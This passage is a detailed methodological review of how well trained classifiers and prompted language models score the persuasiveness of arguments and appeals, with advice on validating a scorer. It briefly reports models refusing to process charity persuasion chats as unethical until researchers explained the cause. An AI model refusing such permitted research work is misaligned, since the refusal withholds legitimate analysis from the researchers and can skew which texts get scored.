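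### From Reddit to the Supreme Court

The ratings in those studies come from people who judged someone else's argument. Sudharsan and Pacheco instead tested transfer between two kinds of outcome. They took 7,500 texts from Reddit's Change My View and 7,500 from Supreme Court oral arguments, and each set was split equally into successful, unsuccessful and neutral texts. A Reddit reply counted as successful if it won a delta, and a court argument if it came from the side that won the case. Neutral texts don't argue for anything, such as "Yes, I agree", though in the court data they also include texts from cases without a clear outcome.

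They trained RoBERTa on one corpus and tested it on the other and on Anthropic's data, where success means that a reader's agreement shifted. In some versions, they added tags to the text. A first model split each text into segments and tagged each one as a claim, a premise (a reason or evidence for a claim) or neither. It could also tag the type, such as a premise that appeals to emotion. The table gives F1 scores.

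| Trained on | Tags | Tested on Change My View | Supreme Court | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View | None | 0.570 | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Change My View | Claims and premises | 0.570 | 0.377 | 0.319 |
| Change My View | The same, with types | 0.561 | 0.331 | 0.344 |
| Supreme Court | None | 0.172 | 0.689 | 0.263 |
| Supreme Court | Claims and premises | 0.197 | 0.698 | 0.310 |
| Supreme Court | The same, with types | 0.194 | 0.686 | 0.272 |

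Without tags, F1 on the court arguments drops from 0.689 to 0.311 when the training texts come from Reddit, and F1 on Change My View drops from 0.570 to 0.172 when they come from the court. Judging how bad these drops are requires the score of a model that has learned nothing.

Suppose a model labels every text "neutral". A third of the texts are neutral, so its precision on that class is 1/3 and its recall is 1. The F1 for the class is 2 × 1/3 × 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. The F1 for each of the other two classes is 0, so the average over the three classes (macro F1) is 0.167. Other strategies that require no knowledge of persuasion score higher.

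| What the model does | Expected macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Gives every text the same label | 0.167 |
| Picks between two labels at random | 0.267 |
| Picks among all three labels at random | 0.333 |
| Recognises every neutral text, and guesses between success and failure | 0.667 |

Sudharsan and Pacheco don't state how they averaged F1, but the macro average fits best. If they had pooled all the texts, F1 would equal accuracy, and 0.172 would mean the model was right about one time in six, worse than giving every text the same label.

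On that reading, the court-trained model gave almost all the Reddit replies one label. A smaller model, DistilBERT, scored 0.168, even closer to 0.167. Court arguments are far longer than Reddit replies and follow their own conventions, so a model that had learned to sort them by length or by courtroom phrases might well give every Reddit reply the same label. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

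The Reddit-trained model's score of 0.311 on court arguments is also below the 0.333 that random labels would get. Sudharsan and Pacheco conclude that argument tags "significantly improve" detection across domains. Tags raise the court-trained model's score on Reddit from 0.172 to 0.197, but a model could gain that much just by occasionally using a second label. The gain in the other direction is better evidence, because tags raise the Reddit-trained model's score on court arguments to 0.377, which is above chance, and DistilBERT's from 0.322 to 0.400. The tags therefore probably help a model apply some of what it learned on Reddit to court arguments, but its score there is still much closer to chance than to its score on Reddit.

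The best choice of tags is also hard to predict. Marking only claims and premises worked best on the court arguments, while adding the types worked best on Anthropic's data. The tags were also less reliable on unfamiliar text. The model that separated claims from premises had an F1 of 0.855 on Change My View, 0.702 on hand-labelled court arguments and 0.564 on Anthropic's texts. For the types, F1 was only 0.368 on the court arguments and 0.230 on Anthropic's texts. A user scoring appeals would have to label some of them to check whether the tags were accurate and whether they helped.

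The last line of the guessing table also casts some doubt on the models' scores on their own corpora. A model that recognised every neutral text and guessed at random between successful and unsuccessful for the rest would score 0.667, close to the 0.689 on court arguments and well above the 0.570 on Change My View. The results don't include separate scores for the three classes, so it isn't clear that either model could tell a successful argument from an unsuccessful one, even in its own corpus. If arguments from one case appeared in both the training and test texts, the court model could also have used the names in them to learn which side won.

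### What a shortcut looks like

The clearest evidence on what models learn instead of the intended concept comes from the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, reviewed 52 datasets for this task and chose 17. From each, they took 850 sentences with an argument and 850 without. They trained four BERT-family models on each dataset separately and tested them on all 17. They later repeated the experiment, training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out.

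The best of the four models averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 when trained and tested on the same dataset. On datasets the models were not trained on, 97% of scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5, which is about what random labels would score on two equal classes. Some models transferred well, mostly between similar texts. For example, one trained on a set of scientific abstracts scored 0.82 on another set.

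To find out what the models relied on, Feger and colleagues removed the function words ("the", "against", "because"), the other words that link ideas, and the punctuation, which cut about half the words. The debate argument about private cars from the opening section would become something like "cities close centres private cars exhaust fumes cause asthma traffic mean fewer sick children". The subject is still obvious, but the words that mark the proposal ("should") and its reason ("because") are gone.

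BERT's average over all 289 combinations of training and test data fell only from 0.58 on the complete texts to 0.56 on the altered ones, and RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. A model that recognised arguments by their structure should have done much worse on the altered texts. Only WRAP, which two of the researchers had built to recognise arguments across topics, lost more. It had the best average on the complete texts, 0.61, and fell to 0.56.

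The small loss alone doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut, because BERT's 0.58 was already close to chance and had little room to fall. The argument also depends on how well the models do with the same stripped text when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. The table gives the score of the best of the four models for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Home, full text | Home, stripped text | Held out, full text |
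|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | Mixed online sources | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| CMV | Change My View | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| FINARG | Companies' earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| SCIARK | Scientific abstracts | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ARGUMINSCI | Computer graphics papers | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| AFS | Debate websites | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| AEC | Debate websites | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In AFS, topic words are nearly enough to predict the label (0.81), but models trained on the 16 other datasets reach only 0.60 there. Topic words can work this well within a dataset because its arguments and other sentences tend to be about slightly different things. Topics differ between datasets, and the vocabularies of any two overlap by only 7% to 36%. So the models had learned which words go with the label in a particular dataset, a shortcut that raises their scores when they are tested on that same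 dataset.

AEC uses the SwanRank sentences but labels them by whether they contain one of five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A model can learn that rule almost perfectly, which explains the score of 0.96 on AEC itself. The rule would accept "So, see you on Saturday" as an argument and reject the argument about private cars. It is of little use elsewhere, and models trained on AEC reach at most 0.63 on any other dataset. With AEC, removing the function words destroys the result on the dataset itself, because the five expressions are mostly function words.

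The test therefore has no single passing result. A small drop suggests that a model relies on subject words, and a large drop may only mean that it relies on a handful of keywords. AEC's large drop indicates that the model did not understand argument structure. The highest home score in the study is for the dataset with the crudest rule, which is a good reason not to choose a scorer by its benchmark result.

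Shortcuts explain only part of the loss. Some datasets also count a sentence as an argument if it makes a claim, while others require it to give evidence. On average, the models missed 44% of the arguments but wrongly flagged only 26% of the other sentences, an imbalance that a change of definition could produce.

None of these studies ran the word-removal test on a persuasiveness score, and the result would be harder to interpret. An argument about payday loans is strong partly because it mentions interest rates and debt, and those words would remain after the removal. Relying on subject words could therefore be justified. Researchers would still need to show that those words remain useful in another corpus, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.27 in Ji's experiment suggests that many of them don't.

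### Would more corpora help?

An optimistic explanation is that the training corpora have been too few and too narrow. A model that sees 17 collections can't rely on the vocabulary of one. Feger's results partly support this. Training BERT on 16 datasets at once raised its average on the remaining one to 0.64, compared with 0.58 when it was trained on a single dataset. It also made BERT slightly more dependent on function words, as expected if pooling discourages shortcuts. However, the pooled models had 16 times as many training sentences, and nobody checked how much of the gain came from the extra data.

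In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) had experts and crowd workers rate 5,285 texts on the same scales. The texts were answers from a question-and-answer site, posts from debate forums and restaurant reviews. A single model trained on all three domains did better in individual domains than models trained on only one. Because its training data included texts from every domain it was tested on, the result shows that adding other domains helps when the target domain is already in the training data, but not what happens when it is missing.

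Their data also give a reason for caution about using debates as a source of labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between experts and crowd workers on overall quality was 0.53 for the answers, 0.33 for the reviews and 0.19 for the debate posts. Irony and rhetorical questions caused some of the disagreement. If people disagree most about debate posts, each one added to the pool brings a good deal of noise.

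Lauscher's team tested their models on IBM-Rank-30k. Nguyen reports that the model trained only on debate posts correlated better with IBM's ratings than the one trained on all three domains. This suggests that a relevant corpus was more useful than a varied one. In the reverse test, a model trained on IBM-Rank-30k did much worse on the team's new texts.

For appeals and petitions, the pessimistic reading is better supported. The good all-but-one results come from tests in which the training pool included a corpus closely related to the held-out one. IDEA, which comes closest to having no related corpus in the pool, gave 0.05. A stricter version of Fromm's experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could train on UKPConvArg and SwanRank together and test on IBM-Rank-30k, so that the training data contained no arguments by paid contributors. Training on the two corpora separately gave 0.03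 and 0.08. If training on both gave 0.3 or more, the variety of the training data would explain the improvement. If the result stayed near 0.1, the 0.465 must have depended on IBM-ArgQ, and a pool of debate corpora would be a poor basis for scoring other kinds of text.

Pooling corpora can't correct for training on quality ratings instead of persuasion, since adding a sixth corpus of quality ratings only trains the model further to predict quality ratings.

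Three experiments from 2026 bear on the question but don't settle it. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) addresses a related task, telling propaganda from reliable news. The performance of a model that used only the text collapsed in two of the tests in which the training and test articles differed systematically. Adding features for 23 persuasion techniques made the model more robust and raised F1 by about 42% on average, although it did slightly worse with them when the researchers split the articles at random. The tags that Sudharsan and Pacheco added also helped more when the test data differed from the training data, but the strategy scores that Ji and colleagues added helped slightly less on held-out corpora than within a corpus (an average gain of 0.024 against 0.030). The gain for propaganda is far larger than in either of those studies, perhaps because the text-only model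 was simple and had more room to improve.

The highest figure for a persuasiveness score comes from *SAD* (2026), a dataset of argumentative dialogues. The team trained language models to predict how many likes an argument received, given the topic, the side and the earlier conversation. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with votes on Change My View. The difference between this and Ji's 0.27 is not evidence of progress on transfer, because likes and votes both measure onlookers' approval, and if the training dialogues came from the same forum, 0.66 is a result within one corpus. Onlookers may also vote for a reply that doesn't persuade the original poster.

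Models trained on narrower labels seem to transfer better to new corpora. *ARGUS* (2026) trained models to detect storytelling in persuasive texts and tested them on two datasets from other projects. The F1 on one was 0.78, lower than on the ARGUS texts but still useful, and the result on the other was similar. A detector from one of those projects did less well on the ARGUS texts, so the direction of transfer mattered here too. Readers can mostly tell from a passage itself whether it tells a story, but its persuasiveness depends on who reads it and what they are asked to do.

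## Prompting a general language model instead of training a classifier

A prompted judge may avoid these losses because it has no source corpus from which to learn to associate one website's vocabulary with high ratings. It can also score a charity appeal as readily as a debate speech. But a general language model's training text may include the corpora that researchers test it on, such as Change My View discussions, which are public along with their deltas.

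Transfer is also harder to measure without a source corpus, because there is no original score to compare a new result with. A user can only check whether the same judge does about equally well on different corpora and questions. So far the results vary widely. With a short prompt and no examples, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on one corpus and 33% on another.

### Picking the winning reply

Labruna and colleagues gave five models 807 of the matched pairs of replies from Change My View. Each model scored the two replies separately, and the reply with the higher score counted as its choice. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the reply that had won a delta, where guessing would give 50%.

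| What the score was based on | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 56.7 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Reply and original post | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| Reply and post, with an explanation | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 60.4 |
| Six strategy prompts, averaged | 60.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Six strategy prompts, trained network | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

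Adding the original post helped every model, by 3 to 6 points, probably because a reply that suits one poster may not suit another. Asking for an explanation as well made no consistent difference.

The strategy prompts work in two steps. The model first analyses how the reply uses one of six strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem. It then uses that analysis to rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. Repeating both steps for the other five strategies gives six ratings of the reply's persuasiveness, rather than a measurement of each strategy. In the last row, a small neural network receives each reply's six ratings, their average and two measures of how they vary. It is trained on 2,746 other pairs to pick the winner.

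Averaging several ratings reduces noise, which alone could explain the gain. To test this, Labruna's team averaged six ratings, each given after a general analysis. The prompts were at least as long as the strategy prompts but didn't mention strategies. The four models tested this way scored 57.5% to 60.6%, compared with 60.7% to 62.8% with strategies. The strategies therefore seem to help a little, though the difference for Gemini 1.5 was only 0.1 percentage points.

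The best figure, 64.5%, came from combining prompting with a network trained on Change My View's own labels. The team also chose its strategy prompts by their accuracy on other labelled pairs from the forum. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the network was significantly better than the plain average only for o3.

Simply picking the longer reply might work about as well. Chen and colleagues compared nine features of Change My View posts and replies, and found that reply length was the strongest predictor of a delta, with an odds ratio of 1.46. If that ratio is for a difference of one standard deviation, and lengths roughly follow a bell curve, picking the longer of two replies would be right about 60% of the time. Labruna and colleagues don't report a length baseline, so it isn't clear how much their judges improve on a word count.

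### Showing the judge two texts at once

Language models tend to favour the second text when asked which of two appeals is better. Labruna's team measured this order bias in four models. The bias is a drawback of direct comparison, even though comparing two appeals seems more natural than asking for two separate scores.

| Model | Winner shown first | Winner shown second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
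| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.4% | 85.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.6% | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.4% | 84.0% | 60.4% |

Gemma picked the winning reply in 85% of pairs when it came second and 31% when it came first, so swapping the two replies must have changed which one it picked in at least 54% of pairs. For the other models, the minimum is between 41% and 51%. A charity that asked a model only once to compare two drafts would often end up choosing whichever it had pasted in second.

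Comparing two replies may still be worthwhile if their order doesn't favour one side. When the order was random, three of the four models did better this way than when they scored each reply alone, and Llama did only slightly worse.

The obvious fix is to ask twice, with the order of the texts reversed, and accept only answers that agree. If the judges never pick the first text both times, the figures above imply that they would answer consistently for 46% to 59% of pairs, and that 63% to 69% of those answers would be right. For the remaining pairs, the user would learn that the judge has no stable preference.

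### Ranking texts and choosing a cut-off

A judge can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives four appeals scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and only the first persuades its reader. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but a cutoff of 5 would wrongly label three of the four appeals as persuasive.

The GPT-4o results from Gong and colleagues include failures of both ranking and calibration. For UKPConvArg and the IBM corpus, they asked GPT-4o which of two arguments was more persuasive. For the other two datasets, they asked it whether a single text was persuasive, yes or no. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple model trained on other texts from the same dataset, using the 55 features of the Persuasion Index.

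| Dataset | GPT-4o's task | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of the trained feature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | Choose between two | 0.895 | 0.794 | 0.855 | 0.775 |
| IBM | Choose between two | 0.702 | 0.503 | 0.650 | 0.590 |
| Change My View | Yes or no | 0.563 | 0.436 | 0.528 | 0.585 |
| Anthropic | Yes or no | 0.326 | 0.984 | 0.328 | 0.533 |

On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o called more than 99% of the arguments persuasive, but only about a third had raised the reader's agreement by more than one point. Answering "no" every time would have been right 67% of the time, more often than either model in the table. This is a failure of calibration, and it leaves GPT-4o's ability to rank arguments almost untested, because it gave nearly all of them the same answer. The wording of the question may be part of the cause. Every text in the dataset is an attempt to persuade,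 so "persuasive" fairly describes most of them, even if a particular reader's agreement didn't change.

On Change My View, the problem is that GPT-4o doesn't rank the replies that won a delta much higher than the others. Judging from the figures, it said yes to 44% of the replies that had won a delta and 37% of the rest. Moving the cut-off would raise or lower both percentages without separating the groups much better. GPT-4o might do somewhat better if the prompt included the original post, which was left out here but helped all five of Labruna's models.

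The contrast between 0.855 and 0.328 therefore exaggerates how much the corpus matters, because the task changed too. Choosing between two arguments requires no cut-off. A fairer test would also ask GPT-4o to choose between pairs of arguments from Anthropic's data. (GPT-4o seems to share the order bias. On the IBM pairs, it chose the first argument only about 35% of the time, although the raters had preferred it in about 49% of pairs.)

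Newer models also differ widely in how readily they accept a reply as persuasive. Chen and colleagues showed eight models 3,016 successful and 3,016 unsuccessful replies from Change My View, one at a time, and asked each model to answer as the original poster. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% and 75%. Despite this difference, the two models separate successful from unsuccessful replies about equally badly, with total error rates of 44% and 46%.

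The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a model judges a text persuasive. When Chen's team asked the models to judge as outside observers instead of as the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. A result such as "the judge found 70% of our appeals persuasive" therefore depends on the choice of model and prompt at least as much as on the appeals.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, agreed with the posters most often, about 59% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o-mini. That is a small improvement for a gap of several model generations. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because each label records one person's reaction, and another reader might have reacted differently to the same reply.

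### Ratings are easier than outcomes

GPT-4o did better than the trained feature model on both datasets of quality ratings and worse on both datasets of outcomes. The 6-point lead on the IBM corpus could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. The task may again explain part of this pattern, since only the ratings came in pairs. Still, earlier work suggests the same pattern.

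In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 833 political debates from debate.org, a website whose users voted on which side had argued more convincingly. The possible answers were for, against and tie, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). Llama 2 matched it in only 25%.

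On a smaller set of debates, the models also had to predict which side a voter agreed with afterwards, given the debate and the voter's background. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and crowd workers 40%. For predicting the same voters' opinions before the debate, having labels from the right audience helped more than a general ability to read arguments. GPT-4 was right 43% of the time, or 45% when its prompt also included the voters' positions on other issues, while a conventional model trained on voters' backgrounds and those positions was right at least 55% of the time.

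A trained model can also do well across genres if what it predicts is visible in the text. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive. The texts came from five sources, including presidential debates, clickbait and the PersuasionForGood charity chats. Crowd workers then judged which version of each text used more persuasive language, and by how much. A classifier trained on 2,697 such pairs had a rank correlation of 0.845 with their judgements, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length alone.

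Pauli and colleagues report that the classifier still worked well on sources left out of its training, including the charity chats. This is a far better transfer result than those for argument quality, but the task is easier because both texts in a pair have the same subject and raters always answer the same question. The same few language models also did all the rewriting, so the classifier may have learned how those models write when asked to sound persuasive. Pauli and colleagues say they measure persuasive style and not whether a text succeeds, so a charity could use the classifier to judge which of two versions sounds more like a sales pitch, but not which would raise more money.

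### Guessing how much people gave

To predict donations directly, Labruna and colleagues showed Gemma and o3 the persuader's side of the PersuasionForGood chats and asked how many dollars the listener had donated. The first prompt included a range of $0 to $700 and a note that people usually donate around $2. The second left out the range. The team then trained a network on 711 chats to predict the donation from the six strategy ratings, and tested both the prompts and the network on 153 other chats.

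The two models' root mean square error averaged $152 with the first prompt and $102 with the second, compared with $4.63 for the trained network. A network that had learned only that donations are small would have reduced the error just as much, so the difference doesn't show that analysing strategies helped.

The natural comparison is with a rule that predicts the average donation for everyone. The study reports no such baseline, but its R-squared values reveal the result:

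R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of always predicting the average)

The network's mean squared error was 21.41 and its R² was −0.19, so it did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the text and always predicts the average of the test chats. The rule's mean squared error was 21.41 ÷ 1.19, or about 18, and its root mean square error was about $4.24. A charity wouldn't know the average of the test chats beforehand, but the average of the 711 training chats would probably have been close.

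The squared errors of the plain prompts also make the typical answer look worse than it was, because squaring gives a few wild answers a lot of weight. With the second prompt, Gemma's average absolute error was $18. Three or four answers that were about $700 too high, with the rest off by around $2.50, would produce both that average and Gemma's squared-error figure. If that is what happened, capping the answers at a few dollars would have removed most of the error without any training.

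The fall from $152 to $4.63 is evidence that the network learned the scale of donations, but there is no sign that it learned which messages raise more money. A rank correlation between predicted and actual donations would help show whether it did, but Labruna and colleagues don't report one.

Their result on Anthropic's data is stronger, with an R² of 0.81 for the reader's final agreement. But the network also received the reader's agreement before reading, which must account for much of that. They don't compare the network with a baseline that repeats the first rating.

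In the donation test, the models also often refused to process the chats, on the grounds that helping to persuade people to donate money was unethical. The researchers got fewer refusals after explaining in the prompt that the dataset served a good cause. A charity may also get refusals, and if the models refuse emotional or pushy appeals more often, the texts that do get scored will be unrepresentative.

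### Model graders in persuasion evaluations

AI developers have a strong reason to want a reliable judge, because testing every new model's persuasiveness on people is slow and expensive, while a model can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon. Rescala and colleagues proposed their tests partly as a cheap substitute for such experiments.

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card. The researchers used a model grader only to count manipulative tactics, and measured outcomes by people's own beliefs and choices, including whether to commit money. They noted that a strong link between tactics and outcomes would let developers estimate a model's manipulative impact before release from its replies alone. They found no consistent link, so developers still need human studies to find out whether a model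 changes people's beliefs or behaviour.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues with a model grader, reports a more favourable result. The grader's "effect" score had a high AUC against deltas on Change My View, which seems to contradict the poor results from Chen's eight models. The likely explanation is that the grader could read how the poster responded. *Ψ-Bench* didn't check the effect score on its other dataset, of counselling answers, because that dataset contains no follow-up reactions from patients. It instead checked the grader's quality score against experts' ratings, which don't measure whether a patient acted on the advice. Recognising from a reply that someone has changed their mind is much easier than predicting it from the argument. A grader that relies on replies may be useful for sorting finished conversations, but someone drafting an appeal has no reply to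 give it.

Using several models as graders doesn't necessarily help. In Chen's study, the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so a unanimous panel could still be wrong. Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that brought in new vocabulary, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A fundraiser who edits a letter to raise a model's score may therefore remove what would have persuaded a donor to give.

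### Choosing between them

A prompted judge is a reasonable choice when nobody has labels from the target setting and the target is either visible in the text or a quality rating. A teacher could use one to compare two essays, provided the prompt includes the assignment and the teacher runs the comparison with the essays in both orders. Separate scores from 1 to 10 are less informative than the scale suggests. In Labruna's tests, most scores fell between 6 and 8, and Llama never gave a 3 or a 5.

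A trained classifier is preferable when a measurement must be repeated over a long period or needs a fixed cut-off. A historian comparing speeches from different decades needs the scorer to stay the same throughout the project, but the company behind a hosted model may replace it halfway through. Training also makes sense for an organisation with its own outcome records. Gong's feature model beat GPT-4o on both outcome datasets after learning from about 6,500 and 3,100 local examples. But its 58.5% on Change My View is modest, and Labruna's 711 charity chats weren't enough to beat the average.

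With that much local data, it takes little extra work to add a prompted judge's ratings to the trained model's inputs and keep them if they improve predictions on texts held back from training. A charity with two drafts and no records can still use a prompted judge to rate them, but the ratings will be based on general knowledge rather than data about its donors.

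## Testing a scorer on a sample from the new setting

Published transfer tests can show whether a scorer is worth trying on charity appeals, but not how well it ranks a particular charity's letters. To find that out, the charity has to collect people's judgements of, or responses to, a sample of its letters and compare them with the scores.

Researchers often do less checking than this. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 27 papers in leading social science journals that used prompted language models to measure social concepts, covering 50 measurement tasks. Eight of the tasks had no reported check of the scores. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of check, usually a comparison with people's labels or another existing measure.

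Suppose a charity has 6,000 old appeals and wants a scorer to rank them by how convincing its supporters would find them.

### Setting the pass mark

The charity wants a quality rating, so it needs ratings from supporters rather than donation records.

The charity should also decide how accurate the scores have to be before anyone sees the results. A rank correlation is hard to judge by itself, but it converts easily into the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order as the supporters do. If the scores and ratings both roughly follow a bell curve and r is their correlation, then:

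share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Suppose the charity decides that the effort is justified only at 60% or above, which requires a correlation of about 0.31. Someone who had already seen a result of 0.28, or 59%, could easily decide that this was close enough.

Yes-or-no labels need two limits, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. A company screening a chatbot for threats might accept ten false alarms for every threat it catches, but that many false alarms would make the labels useless to a historian counting threats in speeches.

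### Choosing the texts

In some of the studies reviewed by Desai and colleagues, researchers checked very small samples, such as 50 out of 68,000 posts. The problem is the small number of texts, not the small fraction of the collection. A random sample of 400 gives almost the same precision for a collection of 6,000 texts as for a million. Logical appeals make up about 7.5% of the labelled sentences in PersuasionForGood, so a sample of 50 sentences would contain about four of them.

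A random sample can also miss small groups of texts. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how the use of "consider" has changed in English, divided its material by decade and genre and sampled from each part in proportion to its size. The charity could divide its appeals by cause and then by score, taking equal numbers from each fifth of the scores. This ensures that the sample includes enough high-scoring appeals, which the charity is most likely to reuse.

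The sample should cover the full range of scores, because taking only the highest and lowest inflates the correlation. If the correlation across all 6,000 appeals is 0.35, a sample from just the top and bottom fifths would give about 0.48, since it leaves out the middling texts that are hardest to order. A charity can include extra high-scoring texts if it weights each text by the number of appeals it represents.

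The next decision is how many texts to label. Sampling error in a correlation isn't symmetrical, so the usual method transforms the correlation, adds and subtracts the margin, and transforms back. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends this Fisher transformation for rank correlations. With n texts, the 95% interval is:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2) ÷ (n − 3)))

The r²/2 term is a common adjustment for the use of ranks. The table shows the intervals for an observed correlation of 0.35.

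| Texts | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.52 | 55% to 67% |
| 400 | 0.26 to 0.44 | 58% to 64% |
| 1,900 | 0.31 to 0.39 | 60% to 63% |

After a test on 100 texts, the scorer could still be barely better than a coin flip or quite useful. Showing that it reaches the charity's 60% would take about 1,900 texts, and even 400 would be too few, mostly because a correlation of 0.35 is so close to the pass mark. If the charity observed a correlation of 0.50, about 85 texts would be enough. It therefore makes sense to start with 100 and label more only if the result is close. The charity should plan this in advance, because adding texts until the result passes would make a lucky pass more likely.

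These intervals treat the texts as independent. Letters about the same cause resemble one another, so 400 letters about four causes are weak evidence about a fifth, and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Ten letters on each of 40 causes would be much better.

### Collecting ratings or outcomes

For human labels, Desai and colleagues recommend a written guide, training for raters, several labels per text and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They also recommend discussing disagreements to refine the definition. Researchers should hold these discussions on practice texts, because discussion during the test would make the raters' errors less independent and their agreement misleadingly high.

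Raters shouldn't see the model's scores. In *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), a study of a public-sector system, experts received three identical copies of 200 records with the model's labels hidden, and the instructions banned automated tools. That ban is also important for paid online raters, because if they paste the appeals into a chatbot, the charity will be comparing one model with another.

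The raters should also come from the audience the charity wants to persuade. Its own fundraisers know the letters too well to stand in for supporters.

If the target is an outcome such as donations, the charity should assign appeals to recipients at random, so that no appeal goes to a systematically more loyal audience. Each appeal also needs many recipients. Suppose the true donation rates of a set of appeals average 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between appeals. If 500 people receive each appeal, chance adds an error to each observed rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.97 points. A scorer that predicted the true rates perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.72 with the observed rates. With 5,000 recipients per appeal, the correlation would be about 0.96.

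### The noise ceiling

The same limit applies to ratings. An average rating combines what the whole audience would say with the accidents of who happened to rate the text, and no scorer can predict the accidents. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, give the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, where R₁ is the reliability of one rater:

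Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The noise ceiling is the square root of Rₖ. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this ceiling for models that predict human ratings of word meaning. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the formula gives the following results.

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

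A correlation of 0.35 with the average of three raters implies a correlation of about 0.47 (0.35 ÷ 0.75) with the ratings of a very large group of supporters.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They collected two new sets of ratings, with 13 raters per pair in each, and the averages from the two sets agreed at 0.94. The formula needed only two ratings per pair to predict very closely how reliable averages of up to 13 raters would be.

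With a fixed budget, it is usually better to label more texts than to get ten ratings for each one. With 1,200 ratings, the charity could get three for each of 400 texts or ten for each of 120. After dividing by the noise ceiling, the interval for this scorer is about 0.34 to 0.58 with the first design and about 0.28 to 0.63 with the second. With one rating for each of 1,200 texts, the charity could not estimate reliability.

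The ceiling is an estimate, so it has a margin of error. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* covers ways to choose a sample size with this in mind. With 100 texts and three raters per text, one standard formula gives a range of about 0.17 to 0.43 around a single-rater reliability of 0.3, which puts the ceiling between about 0.62 and 0.83. A scorer can also exceed its estimated ceiling by luck, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out.

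A prompted judge adds its own noise if it scores the same text differently on different runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) handles a similar problem with retrained image models by multiplying the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.80 and the average rating has a reliability of 0.56, the highest correlation to expect between a single run and the average rating is about 0.67, compared with 0.75 if the judge's scores didn't vary between runs. Averaging several runs recovers some of the difference.

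### How much raters disagree about persuasion

A reliability of 0.3 is, if anything, high for this subject. Ji and colleagues gave their raters a course and a quiz, but the raters still agreed poorly about which strategies an argument used. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.148 on the five-point scale, 0.281 when the team merged the scale into three levels, and 0.321 when they merged it into two.

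The fineness of the scale explains some of the disagreement, because ordinary kappa treats one rater's "probably yes" and another's "definitely yes" as a complete disagreement. Ji and colleagues conclude that it explains much of it, but agreement is still low (0.321) on a plain yes-or-no question, so most of the disagreement remains.

Kappa also shouldn't go directly into the Spearman–Brown formula. Wong and Paritosh explain that the formula works for the intraclass correlation, which is equivalent to a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Entering the kappa of 0.148 would give a ceiling of 0.64 for an average of four raters, and the scores from Ji's model for moral arguments, at 0.73, would exceed it.

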